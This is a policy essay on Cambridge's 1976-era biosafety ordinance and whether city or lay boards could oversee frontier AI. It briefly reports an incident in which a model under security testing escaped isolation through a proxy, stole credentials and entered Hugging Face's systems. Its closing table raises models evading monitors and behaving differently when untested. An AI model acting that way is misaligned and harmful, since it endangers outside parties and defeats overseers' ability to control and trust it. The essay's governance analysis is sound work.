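The company made a poor first impression with a letter to the city that called early fears about recombinant DNA illusory and blamed them on "left wing radicals" and on conservative politicians looking for headlines. Ptashne said he would be willing to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and one said that nobody needed a Nobel Prize to know that accidents happen. An alderman asked the scientists how they thought Somerville felt about something that had frightened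 scientists only five years before. The aldermen refused to issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company gave up on the site in January 1981. The aldermen approved an ordinance that October.

The Genetics Institute next tried Boston, where it hoped to lease space from a hospital beside the working-class neighbourhood of Mission Hill. Residents there had spent years fighting a diesel power plant for the medical district, and flyers soon linked the two projects. The hospital promised to write the NIH Guidelines into the lease. Hundreds of people still came to the hearings, and a residents' committee wanted the city to monitor the sewers of every gene-splicing laboratory and to keep commercial firms out until they fully complied. Boston's medical researchers lobbied hard against these demands, and the city passed rules much like Cambridge's ordinance of 1981. The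 company opened in Boston, but it had no room there for manufacturing and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

The company had twice run into trouble in places with no rules before it settled in Cambridge, which had the best-known ones. Its difficulties came from having to apply while a town was still forming its opinion. Cambridge was partly responsible, because its own dispute had made people in neighbouring towns worry.

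Companies around San Francisco, as one would expect, tried to avoid local regulation. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the firm chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, with people marching in Berkeley and chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus, which was based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

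These moves did little harm to research, because the laboratories opened only a few miles from where they might have been. They also did little to make the region safer, because an infection that could spread through Berkeley could presumably reach the city from Emeryville.

### What inspectors look at

Local review makes research safer only if it changes what people do. Lipson reports that by 2003 an applicant in Cambridge had to give the city's biosafety committee details of, among other things, the host cells and the genes to be altered, the programme for monitoring workers' health, and the contracts for waste removal and pest control. An inspector then visited to check the safety devices, waste containers, warning signs and equipment certificates. A laboratory needed an amended permit to move or to change its containment level.

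The city also ran a training series in September 2002 that gave participants from across New England 16 hours of instruction over four evenings. The Cambridge Public Health Department held two more sessions in 2023, one of which included a mock meeting of an institutional biosafety committee.

Some of this review plainly affected how companies built their laboratories. In December 1985 the company Repligen showed the committee slides of its new laboratory, which had a waste treatment area in the basement behind a dam 31 inches high, sealed with caulk and waterproof paint. Its business plan required a working laboratory by 23 January, and the committee fitted in the final inspection on 21 January. Repligen's landlord was David Clem, who as a councillor in 1976 had "skewered" the scientists for planning their research in a crowded city, according to *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023). He had since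 mortgaged his home to help finance laboratories there.

It is harder to say how much safer the laboratories became. Lipson, who ran the programme, describes the health monitoring that companies had to provide but not its results. He also attributes the improvement partly to investment. Early start-ups worked in old offices and basements with lax housekeeping, and often left safety to a lead scientist with no aptitude for it. Once investors arrived, companies could afford purpose-built laboratories and trained safety staff. Many would probably have hired such staff without a city ordinance, if only to reassure their investors.

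The checks also missed things. A fire alarm once went off by mistake at Biogen, and Cambridge firefighters would not enter the building because they feared what was inside. What the biosafety committee had learned about the laboratory had evidently not reassured the people who would have to go in during an emergency.

### Five gallons down the sink

On 4 June 1982 a technician at Biogen's Cambridge laboratory poured five gallons (about 19 litres) of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink, nearly twice as much as academic laboratories generally grew at a time. At the 1980 hearings Alfred Vellucci had asked whether the company would dump its waste in the city's sewers, and Biogen had agreed to sterilise it first as part of the 1981 bargain.

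When the accident happened, Biogen was asking the city to let it build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria on a scale 100 times larger than the rules allowed. Only weeks earlier, the main news had been that no one objected at its hearing. Now city officials put pointed questions to the company's president, who took water samples from sewer drains near the laboratory. Biogen told the public that the bacteria were "not a dangerous organism". A local newspaper reported that the accident had delayed the plans, but the pilot plant opened about a year later.

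The rules did not prevent the kind of release that residents had predicted, because an ordinance cannot stop a technician from making a mistake at a sink. The city did get the attention of the person in charge, but it had unusual leverage because the company needed its approval for the new plant. A firm that had no request pending might have sent someone more junior.

### Why a clean record proves little

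Cambridge Day reported in 2026 that there had been no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research in Cambridge "or anywhere else". It is hard to credit local review for Cambridge's record, since towns without a biosafety committee had no known crises either.

Suppose that a city's 100 laboratories have each run for 50 years, a total of 5,000 laboratory-years, and that local review halves the chance of an outbreak.

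| Yearly chance of an outbreak per laboratory, without review | Chance of a clean record without review | Chance of a clean record with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

If the hazard was large, a clean record would be about twelve times as likely with review as without it, and so would be good evidence that review works. A clean record would be almost no evidence about review if the hazard was tiny, because the record would almost certainly be clean either way. Experience with gene splicing suggests that the hazard was tiny.

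Smaller accidents would be a better measure of safety because they happen often enough to compare. Researchers could count spills, staff infections and failed alarms in towns with and without laboratory inspections. Reporting would have to be equally complete in both, which is unlikely because a town that inspects its laboratories will learn of more accidents even if it has fewer.

### Whether residents came to accept the laboratories

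In October 1980 several residents told the city that Biogen would bring "biological pollution" to East Cambridge, as McKibben reported. Opposition largely faded within two years, and by 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own gene-splicing rules. Cambridge had more than 40 firms doing gene-splicing work in 2000, according to *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000), and 130 biotechnology companies held permits there by 2026.

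These figures are evidence that the laboratories and the rules could grow together, but weaker evidence that the rules won people over. The biotechnology industry promoted many of the later ordinances, so a town may have adopted one because its leaders wanted tax revenue, not because residents had examined the risk and felt reassured. Fears were also fading among scientists, and years of uneventful research would have calmed people even without a permit system. Scheffler told MIT that residents who now ask about a laboratory's effect on the local environment usually no longer worry about gene splicing itself.

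The acceptance is also incomplete. In 2022 the nearby city of Revere planned to turn a former racetrack into laboratory space, and some opponents invoked the theory that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. They feared a different hazard, so decades of calm about engineered *E. coli* had not made them trust laboratories in general.

### Did the rules help the industry?

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country unexpectedly made Cambridge friendly to business and then kept the industry there. Scheffler finds one mechanism in bank lending. Companies needed bank loans for laboratories because venture capitalists wanted to pay for scientists and not for "bricks and mortar", but banks were reluctant to lend. The finance chief of Vertex, a Cambridge company, complained that they would sooner lend to a pizzeria.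 Lenders had one less risk to consider if the city had already decided what a laboratory could do and was unlikely to change the rules.

The records of Biogen and the Genetics Institute support this, because both companies came to prefer a strict town with settled rules to neighbouring towns with none. But they are only two companies, and the people who praise Cambridge's rules are mostly those who stayed. Firms that chose California because of the ordinance left no testimony in Cambridge's files. In 1982, The New York Times attributed California's faster early growth to its looser regulations.

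Another explanation is that companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Biogen's American advisers insisted on being near them. Lipson and Chalfen, who had enforced the city's rules and may have had reason to credit them, wrote that the universities had drawn many of the laboratories to Cambridge and that many other ventures came directly out of university departments.

Umemura (2025), in *Translating Emergent Technologies into Novel Therapeutics*, adds teaching hospitals, local investors willing to wait for returns, and the land that the city had cleared for NASA. Boston has received more NIH money than any other American city since 1992. Umemura gives the ordinance some credit, saying that it delayed companies at first but later gave them clear and predictable rules. But the ordinance is a small part of a long account, and the engineer Robert Langer named the universities as the most important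 factor.

The timing also fits the rival explanation better. Cambridge had settled its commercial rules by 1981, but ten years later the Boston area had only 10 per cent of American biotechnology companies, compared with 14 per cent around San Francisco. By 2021, Massachusetts had overtaken California in the number of public biotechnology companies, their market value and their research spending. In between, drug companies, many of them in the north-east, had begun to buy in research from small firms, Californian investors had turned to the internet, and in 2002 the Swiss company Novartis had moved its main research arm to Cambridge. The ordinance had barely changed. It could still have helped slowly, as more firms became ready to put up expensive buildings, but it doesn't explain why Massachusetts took the lead when it did.

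San Francisco is a strong counterexample to any claim that an industry needs strict local rules, because its companies looked for lenient towns and flourished. Both regions had outstanding universities, which fits the rival explanation that universities drove the industry's growth. However, San Francisco's success doesn't show that rules were useless in Massachusetts, where a company that wanted to avoid them had to deal with anxious neighbouring towns like Somerville.

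Berkeley is a closer comparison. In *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage*, Lowe and Feldman (2008) found that Berkeley adopted the same biosafety ordinance as Cambridge, but that scientists and entrepreneurs in the two cities came to see the rules in opposite ways. They attribute the difference to how each city had involved its citizens and taught them about the technology. In their other paper, they call Cambridge's ordinance the strictest in the country, which is hard to reconcile with Berkeley having the same one, unless the two tied. If they are right about Berkeley, the text of an ordinance matters less than the public argument that produced it. With only two cities, though, almost any other difference between them could explain the result, including Berkeley's being next to Emeryville.

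A better test would hold distance from the universities constant. Massachusetts towns adopted their rules at different times, so a researcher could pair towns equally far from Harvard and MIT, with similar land and rents, only one of which had adopted rules. She could then count the laboratories built in each before and after. If settled rules help, construction should increase after a town adopts them, especially of manufacturing plants, which need long loans. If the universities explain the growth, the number of laboratories should grow similarly in both towns, whatever their rules. She would have to leave out towns that passed an ordinance because a company was already on its way, since in those towns the planned laboratory prompted the ordinance.

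Even clear evidence in favour of rules would leave open whether lay review helped. A banker gets the same certainty from a permit signed by a health official as from one approved by a citizen board, and Biogen had fought against having its own permit return to the public every year. To find out whether citizens added anything, the researcher would also have to compare towns whose residents had argued over their own rules with towns that simply adopted the industry's model ordinance.

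## The analogy with frontier AI and the reach of local government

On the fiftieth anniversary of the Cambridge dispute in 2026, several scholars recommended the city's example to people worried about AI. Michael John Gorman, who directs the MIT Museum, went furthest in an opinion piece for the Observer, calling the episode a "forgotten blueprint" for governing AI. MIT SHASS's *When the future came to City Hall* (2026) dates the piece to July.

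Gorman thinks the AI debate wrongly assumes that the choice is "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition". In a passage quoted by MIT News, he writes that Cambridge found a third path and that "it runs through the public rather than around it". In a longer extract in MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), he credits the residents of 1976 with giving the city both safety and "the most innovative square mile on the planet". He argues that if the public has no part in decisions about AI, those decisions will be left to the developers, who admit that they cannot control their own creations.

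Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, is more cautious. His essay "Recombining Representation", in the journal Science, revisits the Cambridge hearings. In Rice's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he says that today's technologies may differ from those of fifty years ago, but the ways people weigh their prospects and risks "are often familiar".

Gorman, Campos and Robin Scheffler organised a symposium on the subject at the MIT Museum on 12 June 2026. The programme, described in the MIT Museum's *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*, covered who raises the alarm about a new technology, how institutions respond and how public trust lasts. An accompanying play based on the 1976 hearings ran at City Hall. Gorman and Campos have worked together on this subject, so the opinions they share are not entirely independent.

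In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser draw three principles from the history of nuclear secrecy, gene splicing and the polygraph: self-policing is not enough, oversight must extend beyond researchers, and reviews must recur. They grant that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI.

A national regulator with some public members could satisfy all three principles, so they don't show that a city should do the work. "Blueprint" is a stronger word. The argument for copying Cambridge itself would go roughly like this:

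1. In Cambridge, a board of residents reviewed risky research sensibly, and the research flourished.
2. Frontier AI resembles the gene splicing of 1976 in the respects that made this possible.
3. A similar board could therefore oversee frontier AI.

The first step is weaker than Gorman suggests, because there is little evidence that the city's rules made laboratories safer, and the universities account for much of the industry's growth. But the board did its work well, and that may be enough to proceed to the second step, which is harder to establish.

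### How far the likeness goes

Experts are at least as divided about AI as they were about gene splicing, when Cambridge councillors heard Nobel laureates contradict one another. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same family of techniques, but they disagree in public about whether AI could endanger humanity. Biologists narrowed their dispute within a couple of years. They could measure how long a strain of *E. coli* survived, and the result held for later experiments with the same strain. A test of one AI model is a less reliable guide to its successor, so AI experts may stay divided for longer.

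The analogy is closest on self-policing. Palfrey (2026) wrote in *Holding up more voices in this big week* that on 12 September 2026 the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that it was time to moderate the pace of development. He welcomed this but warned that it was unclear whether anything would change. Paul Berg's committee made a request that was easier to check in 1974, when it asked scientists to put off two specific types of experiment, and they did. AI developers also look more like the private companies of the 1970s than like Harvard. NIH could threaten a university's grants, but the leading AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers.

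Premise 2, that researchers should not be the only judges of their own work, therefore holds for AI about as well as it did for biology.

The Cambridge board started from a detailed national text, the NIH Guidelines, and added conditions of its own. Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier AI. The Governor of California (2025) said he signed SB 53, a state law on frontier models, partly to fill the gap left by Washington's failure to enact "comprehensive, sensible AI policy". But while the Guidelines specified which experiments needed which containment, SB 53 has each large developer write and publish its own safety framework. A city board would have to start from a company's document or write its own standards, and either would be much harder than the task James Sullivan gave the nine Cambridge residents.

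Cambridge also had time to deliberate, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and the board sat for more than four of them. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and had the federal government's approval for a broad launch by 8 July. A board that began work on the day of the preview and took as long as Cambridge's would have reported at the end of October, nearly four months after the approval. By November the company's newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. A city might avoid this problem by reviewing a company's procedures, which presumably change more slowly than its models. It might instead demand a moratorium. Harvard and MIT agreed to theirs, but they were competing for discoveries, and a company competing for customers might be less willing to agree.

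Gorman himself points out another difference: recombinant DNA "was a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", whereas AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. He concludes that the stakes are higher now. That may be so, but the difference also makes Cambridge a worse guide to what a city can do. In 1976 the scientists, the bacteria and the worried neighbours were all in the same city. The researchers who design a frontier model may work in San Francisco while the computers that train it are in Texas, and its users can be almost anywhere.

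For AI that is already in use, the polygraph may be a closer analogy than gene splicing. Judges largely kept lie detectors out of American courtrooms, but employers went on using them. Aidinoff and Kaiser cite a 1983 estimate of more than a million tests a year for hiring, not counting the federal government's. A city council could not have curbed this testing by inspecting the workshop where the machines were built.

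The harm doesn't have to occur near the laboratory either. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, describe a test in which OpenAI looked for security vulnerabilities. A vendor's proxy server, meant to isolate the test, gave the model a route to the open internet. The model stole credentials and moved into the working systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This put people living next to OpenAI's offices in no more danger than Hugging Face's customers on another continent.

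Under Premise 1, people exposed to a risk have a claim to a say in it. A frontier model exposes people across the world, and those who live near the company's headquarters have no special claim. Daniel Branton made a similar objection about escaped bacteria in 1976, but Cambridge could answer that its leaking sewers were at least a local route for the hazard, whereas San Francisco has no comparable route for the risks of a frontier model. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a citizens' council on AI drawn from the whole country, which suits this kind of exposure better.

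### When a city's interests mislead it

A city that weighs only its own gains and losses can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse a research project. Suppose a city must decide on a project, and assume for illustration that benefits and expected harms can be measured in the same units.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Total expected harm | 60 | 150 |
| Net result for everyone | +40 | −50 |
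| City's share of the benefit | 10 | 10 |
| City's share of the harm | 20 | 5 |
| Net result for the city | −10 | +5 |
| City's decision | Refuses | Approves |

In case A the city turns down a worthwhile project, and in case B it approves a harmful one. Either could happen even if the city judged every risk correctly.

A project with total benefit *B* and total expected harm *H* is worth having if *B*/*H* is greater than 1. If the city gets a fraction *b* of the benefit and a fraction *h* of the harm, it gains only if *B*/*H* is greater than *h*/*b*. The two conditions are the same only when *b* and *h* are equal. In case A, the city gets a tenth of the benefit and a third of the harm, so it gains only if the benefits are more than 3.3 times the harms, and they are 1.7 times. In case B, it again gets a tenth of the benefit but only a thirtieth of the harm, so it would accept any project whose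 benefits are more than a third of the harms, and here they are two thirds.

Frontier AI can resemble either case, depending on the harm. A data centre, the warehouse of computers that trains or runs a model, burdens its neighbours with noise and demand for water, while most of the model's users live elsewhere, as in case A. If the harm is a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, the city that hosts the developer gets well-paid jobs and tax revenue but bears only a small part of the danger, as in case B. The more catastrophic and widespread the harm, the more a city's own interests will push it towards leniency. Sidney Udenfriend worried that communities would obstruct harmless research, but for the worst dangers of AI there is more reason to fear that a host city would approve everything.

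The example leaves out that a city's residents may care about outsiders, and a board that took evidence for months might well ask about them. It also leaves out that a project refused by one city may go to the next, so society may lose much less than 40 from the refusal in case A and avoid much less than 50 of harm from the refusal in case B. National governments face a milder form of the same temptation, because they bear more of the harm than a city does but can still leave the rest to foreigners.

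### What cities can refuse

Local governments' strongest powers over AI concern buildings. A city or county decides through zoning whether a site can have a data centre, issues building permits, and enforces noise limits. If it runs the water system, it can also decide whether to supply the site. It has less control over electricity, which usually comes from a private utility regulated by a state commission, though some cities own their utilities.

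Frazier notes that public opposition to data centres is growing, and three American decisions of 2025 give an idea of what it can achieve.

| Place | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson, Arizona | In August the city council unanimously rejected the annexation that would have brought city water to Project Blue, a large data-centre complex | The developer switched to a cooling system that needed much less water and pursued the site outside the city limits |
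| Saline Township, Michigan | In September the township board refused to rezone farmland for a data centre | The developer and landowners sued, the township settled within weeks, and the site became part of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners |
| Chandler, Arizona | In December the city council unanimously refused to rezone a site for a data centre | The developer lost the approval it needed to build there |

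Tucson's refusal changed the design of the project but did not end it. Saline Township, which is tiny compared with the companies involved, could not maintain its refusal, but its settlement brought limits on noise and cooling water, and money for fire services and farmland. Chandler had the clearest success. It refused even though Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who lobbied for the project, had warned that the federal government would soon take such choices away from cities.

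None of these decisions regulated what anyone could train a model to do. Residents talked mostly about water, electricity, noise and land, the issues that zoning and utility law let a local government consider. The same computers may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next, often for a tenant rather than the building's owner, and a building inspector would see no difference.

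On premise 4, a city therefore has real authority over the buildings but very little over the research. It can find out how many gallons a cooling system uses, but it has no ordinary way to learn whether a model in training has become good at breaking into computers. In the gene-splicing cases, one inspection could cover both the building and the research, because the building was one of the main safeguards.

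A city could try to bargain for more. Cambridge had leverage over Biogen in 1982 because the company wanted to build a pilot plant there. Similarly, a town with plenty of land and electricity might ask an AI developer to report serious incidents in return for a permit. This could work if the developer badly needed the site, but the applicant is often a property company with no say over the AI model, and it usually has other towns to approach.

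### Why training moves and models spread

Training a model is a very long calculation on many thousands of chips. Engineers can direct it from another state, sending the data and code over a network, so an AI developer can move the computation without moving its staff. Biotechnology companies did move, but mostly by a few miles, because their founders wanted to stay near Harvard or Berkeley.

Moving is not easy, though, because sites with enough electricity for the largest training runs are scarce and new ones take a long time to build. A developer refused by one town can go to another, but refusals by hundreds of towns might slow the whole industry. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, lists the computing power available through data centres among the things that set the pace of AI development. Local opposition could therefore slow frontier AI without anyone having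 examined a model. This would be a crude form of control, because it would delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

The finished model is even easier to move. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in a computer file. If the developer keeps the file private and lets customers use the model over the internet, a city's ban on the developer's offices does not affect the service. The developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers then lose control. According to Just Security, someone who has the weights can run the model without its original restrictions or modify it for malicious purposes.

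Biologists could weaken their bacteria so that an escaped strain would probably die out, but a copied model file lasts as long as someone keeps it. Most people will abandon an old model when a better one appears, but a criminal who finds it useful can keep it indefinitely. Even the federal government would struggle to regulate open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it only a narrow path to doing so.

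### California's bar on local rules

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a city can no longer pass an ordinance like Cambridge's to address catastrophic risks from AI. State law preempts any rule or law adopted by a city, county or local agency on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk", according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

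The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, so the clause reached back almost nine months. Presumably the legislators wanted to stop cities from passing their own rules while the bill was being debated.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. On a literal reading, the clause leaves cities free to deal with smaller harms. Ordinary rules on zoning, water and noise should also survive, because they aren't specifically about frontier developers. A city could probably still set up an advisory board, but it could not give that board the Cambridge Biohazards Committee's power to approve or refuse experiments.

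There are good reasons for the clause. Catastrophic harms are case B, where a city's own interests are the worst guide. Without the clause, a developer with offices in several cities might face several sets of rules for one model. A state of nearly 40 million people also answers to far more of those at risk. But while the clause protects outsiders from a lenient city, it also stops a strict city from adding to the state's protection, the way Cambridge added to the NIH Guidelines.

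In exchange, Californians got a law that does fairly poorly on the test of information. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. There is also a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, which members of the public can use. But the law exempts these reports from the state's public records act, so residents have no right to read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The law does protect employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and those warnings may be its most useful source of information.

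SB 53 does not apply in Massachusetts, and the Arthur D. Little ruling lets cities there ban hazardous work within their limits. A Cambridge ban on training dangerous models might survive in court, but it would have very little effect because the main developers could train them elsewhere.

### Federal moves against state laws

The federal government may restrict the states in turn. A federal law that displaced state rules on AI developers would normally displace city rules too. By the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no such law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but the administration and members of Congress had made several attempts.

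| Date | Move | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump tells the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | Executive order |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendations to Congress |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose to preempt state AI laws for three years | Draft bill |
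| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, are "impliedly preempted" | Proposed policy statement |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan calls for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws standing | Proposed change to a pending bill |

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can abolish a state's laws in this way. He is an advocate, but he has a strong point about the executive order, which directed federal lawyers to sue and left the decision to the courts.

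Lawsuits can have an effect before anyone wins them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. Butler's group complained that the new version removed many "important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had other reasons to rewrite the law, which its legislature had already amended once, so this is only weak evidence that the suits worked. A small city would find such a suit much harder to withstand than a state would.

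Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the June draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Any overseer would need these powers to pass the test of information, so a city that lost them could not do much with its remaining authority. The bill would leave generally applicable law in place, which ought to include zoning.

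Trahan's November proposal is "floor preemption", in which federal rules set a minimum and states can be stricter but not more lenient. The NIH Guidelines worked like this in Cambridge. A floor corrects case B, because a lenient city or state can't waive the national rule. It doesn't correct case A, because a strict city can still refuse a project that would benefit everyone else. A ceiling would prevent a city from blocking worthwhile work, but states and cities couldn't make up for a national rule that was too weak. For catastrophic risks, a floor seems to me the better choice, because a mistaken approval may do far more damage than a mistaken refusal. The answer is less obvious for ordinary data centres.

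Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after that, though a federal standard may follow.

### Review before release

The federal government already does for some AI models roughly what a permit committee does for a laboratory. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June, told agencies to protect federal systems against AI and work with companies on security, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. It stated that it created no mandatory licence, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the framework as a licensing system in practice.

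Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes that the system is "voluntary" in name only. The Center opposes the administration on most things, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called the request "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI was unlikely to treat the request as optional when the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market.

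Unlike a city's oversight, this review applies wherever in the country a company trains its models, and it takes place before release, when the release can still be stopped. Federal officials can also call on specialists and secret intelligence about cyberattacks that no town would see. These are strong reasons to prefer national oversight for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and Conner accepts that the government may have been right to act against Mythos. But the review does not cover a model that a foreign company trains abroad and publishes for anyone to download.

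The federal system does much worse on openness and independence. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. In June, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Conner worries that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but the present rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out. A later president could also drop the whole system, because the rules have no explicit basis in a statute.

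Some of the secrecy is reasonable, just as Boston was right not to publish where the NEIDL keeps its Ebola virus. A contributor to Tech Policy Press sensibly suggests that officials keep their test questions classified but publish the threshold that determines whether a developer's model needs review. Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of nuclear secrecy is a warning against going further. After the war, officials classified whole categories of research by default. The system became a way to silence critics, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

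Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the president. Those changes would make the federal system more accountable but would still give ordinary citizens no part in the review itself. Even in 1976, before any city had intervened, the NIH director took his draft Guidelines to a public meeting.

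## What a lay board could judge about a frontier AI model

The residents who reviewed gene splicing in Cambridge had laboratory plans, a set of national rules and a question to answer. Lay panels on AI have mostly discussed the technology in general, so they offer only indirect evidence for premise 3, that informed lay people can judge whether safeguards are adequate. Applying the Cambridge board's 1976 tasks to one real model is a harder test. Premise 5, that a board can stay independent over time, also needs re-examining because technology companies have begun to fund their own overseers.

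### What lay panels on AI have done

An early example is the People's Panel on AI, which met in England in November 2023 alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) announced that the Sortition Foundation would choose 12 members at random. Eleven took part, according to an account by the organisers published by JRF, a British anti-poverty charity. The selection reflected the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions, levels of deprivation and familiarity with AI.

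Over four days the members went to sessions of the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit. They also questioned experts, tried out AI tools and discussed each day what they had learned. They followed the summit itself on a livestream, which suggests they had little influence over it.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) recorded that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. The members also wanted public involvement to deal with values as well as technology. Two weeks later, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Connected by Data, 2023) mentioned an independent evaluation due within days. Commissioning one was sensible, since the organisers campaign for public participation and had an interest in a good result. But the members never had to decide whether a particular safeguard was good enough, so even a very favourable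 evaluation would provide little evidence about premise 3.

A larger, shorter event took place in Edinburgh in spring 2026. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Many of them were presumably there because of their jobs, so the result cannot show what randomly chosen residents would have concluded from the same material. The assembly recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, and a community benefit trust for any new commercial data centre in Scotland. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, said it showed that people produce well-grounded ideas when they have time to deliberate. The university announced no comparison of participants' opinions before and after, so it is hard to tell whether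 the day changed anyone's mind.

Cambridge held its own discussion of AI in December 2025, at a town hall in the public library. City of Cambridge's *AI and Us* (2026) reports that nearly 150 people came, and that the event included student projects, a talk by a digital artist, two panels and a wall where people could post their hopes and concerns. The town hall may have taught people something about AI, but it didn't test their judgement because, unlike the council hearings of 1976, it didn't require anyone to make a decision, choose between two experts or say which precautions would be enough.

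### Whether the public knows enough

Some British campaigners want the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. Opponents reply that large parts of the public have been badly wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and would probably do no better on AI. This objection is weaker against an assembly, because its members are usually paid for their time and, like the Cambridge board, hear experts at length before they decide.

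However, the reply works only if there is enough good evidence. Even at eight hours a day, the People's Panel would have had 32 hours to cover all of AI, less than half the time the Cambridge board spent hearing testimony on one kind of laboratory. A panel on a particular model would also get most of its facts from the model's developer, and people who listen carefully to one side for a week may become more confident without being better informed.

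Vaccines are also an imperfect comparison, because vaccine researchers have a well-tested answer that the public can get wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the model to do well on them. A lay panel that disagreed with a developer about this risk would therefore not be rejecting an established result. It would also have less established knowledge to learn from than the Cambridge board had.

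### The 1976 tasks applied to Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a useful example because the company published an assessment of the model's risks, outsiders reviewed that assessment, and the model was involved in a serious accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, and much of it concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

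The city manager's letter of August 1976 gave the Cambridge board four subjects to review, counting the two monitoring tasks as one. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI model.

| Task | What a lay board could judge itself | What it would need experts for | What no one can yet establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the national rules | Who set the danger thresholds, who can change them and what reasons they gave | Whether a revised threshold is laxer than the old one | How capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe |
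| Review the containment methods | Whether anyone checks that a test is cut off from the internet | Whether the isolation would hold against a skilled attacker | Whether the model would behave the same if it were sure nobody was testing it |
| Review the monitoring of compliance | How much of the model's work anyone watches, and who reads the alerts | How a model could evade the monitors | How much misbehaviour the monitors miss |
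| Review the accident procedures | How long an accident went unnoticed and whom the company told | Whether the search for similar accidents was thorough | Whether the next model will do the same thing |

For the first task, a board reviewing Mythos 5 would have to use Anthropic's own safety policy in place of national rules. The policy sets levels of capability that call for more caution. The company had recently revised two of them, for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A layperson would notice that the same company had set and revised the levels, and could ask whether anyone outside it had agreed to the changes.

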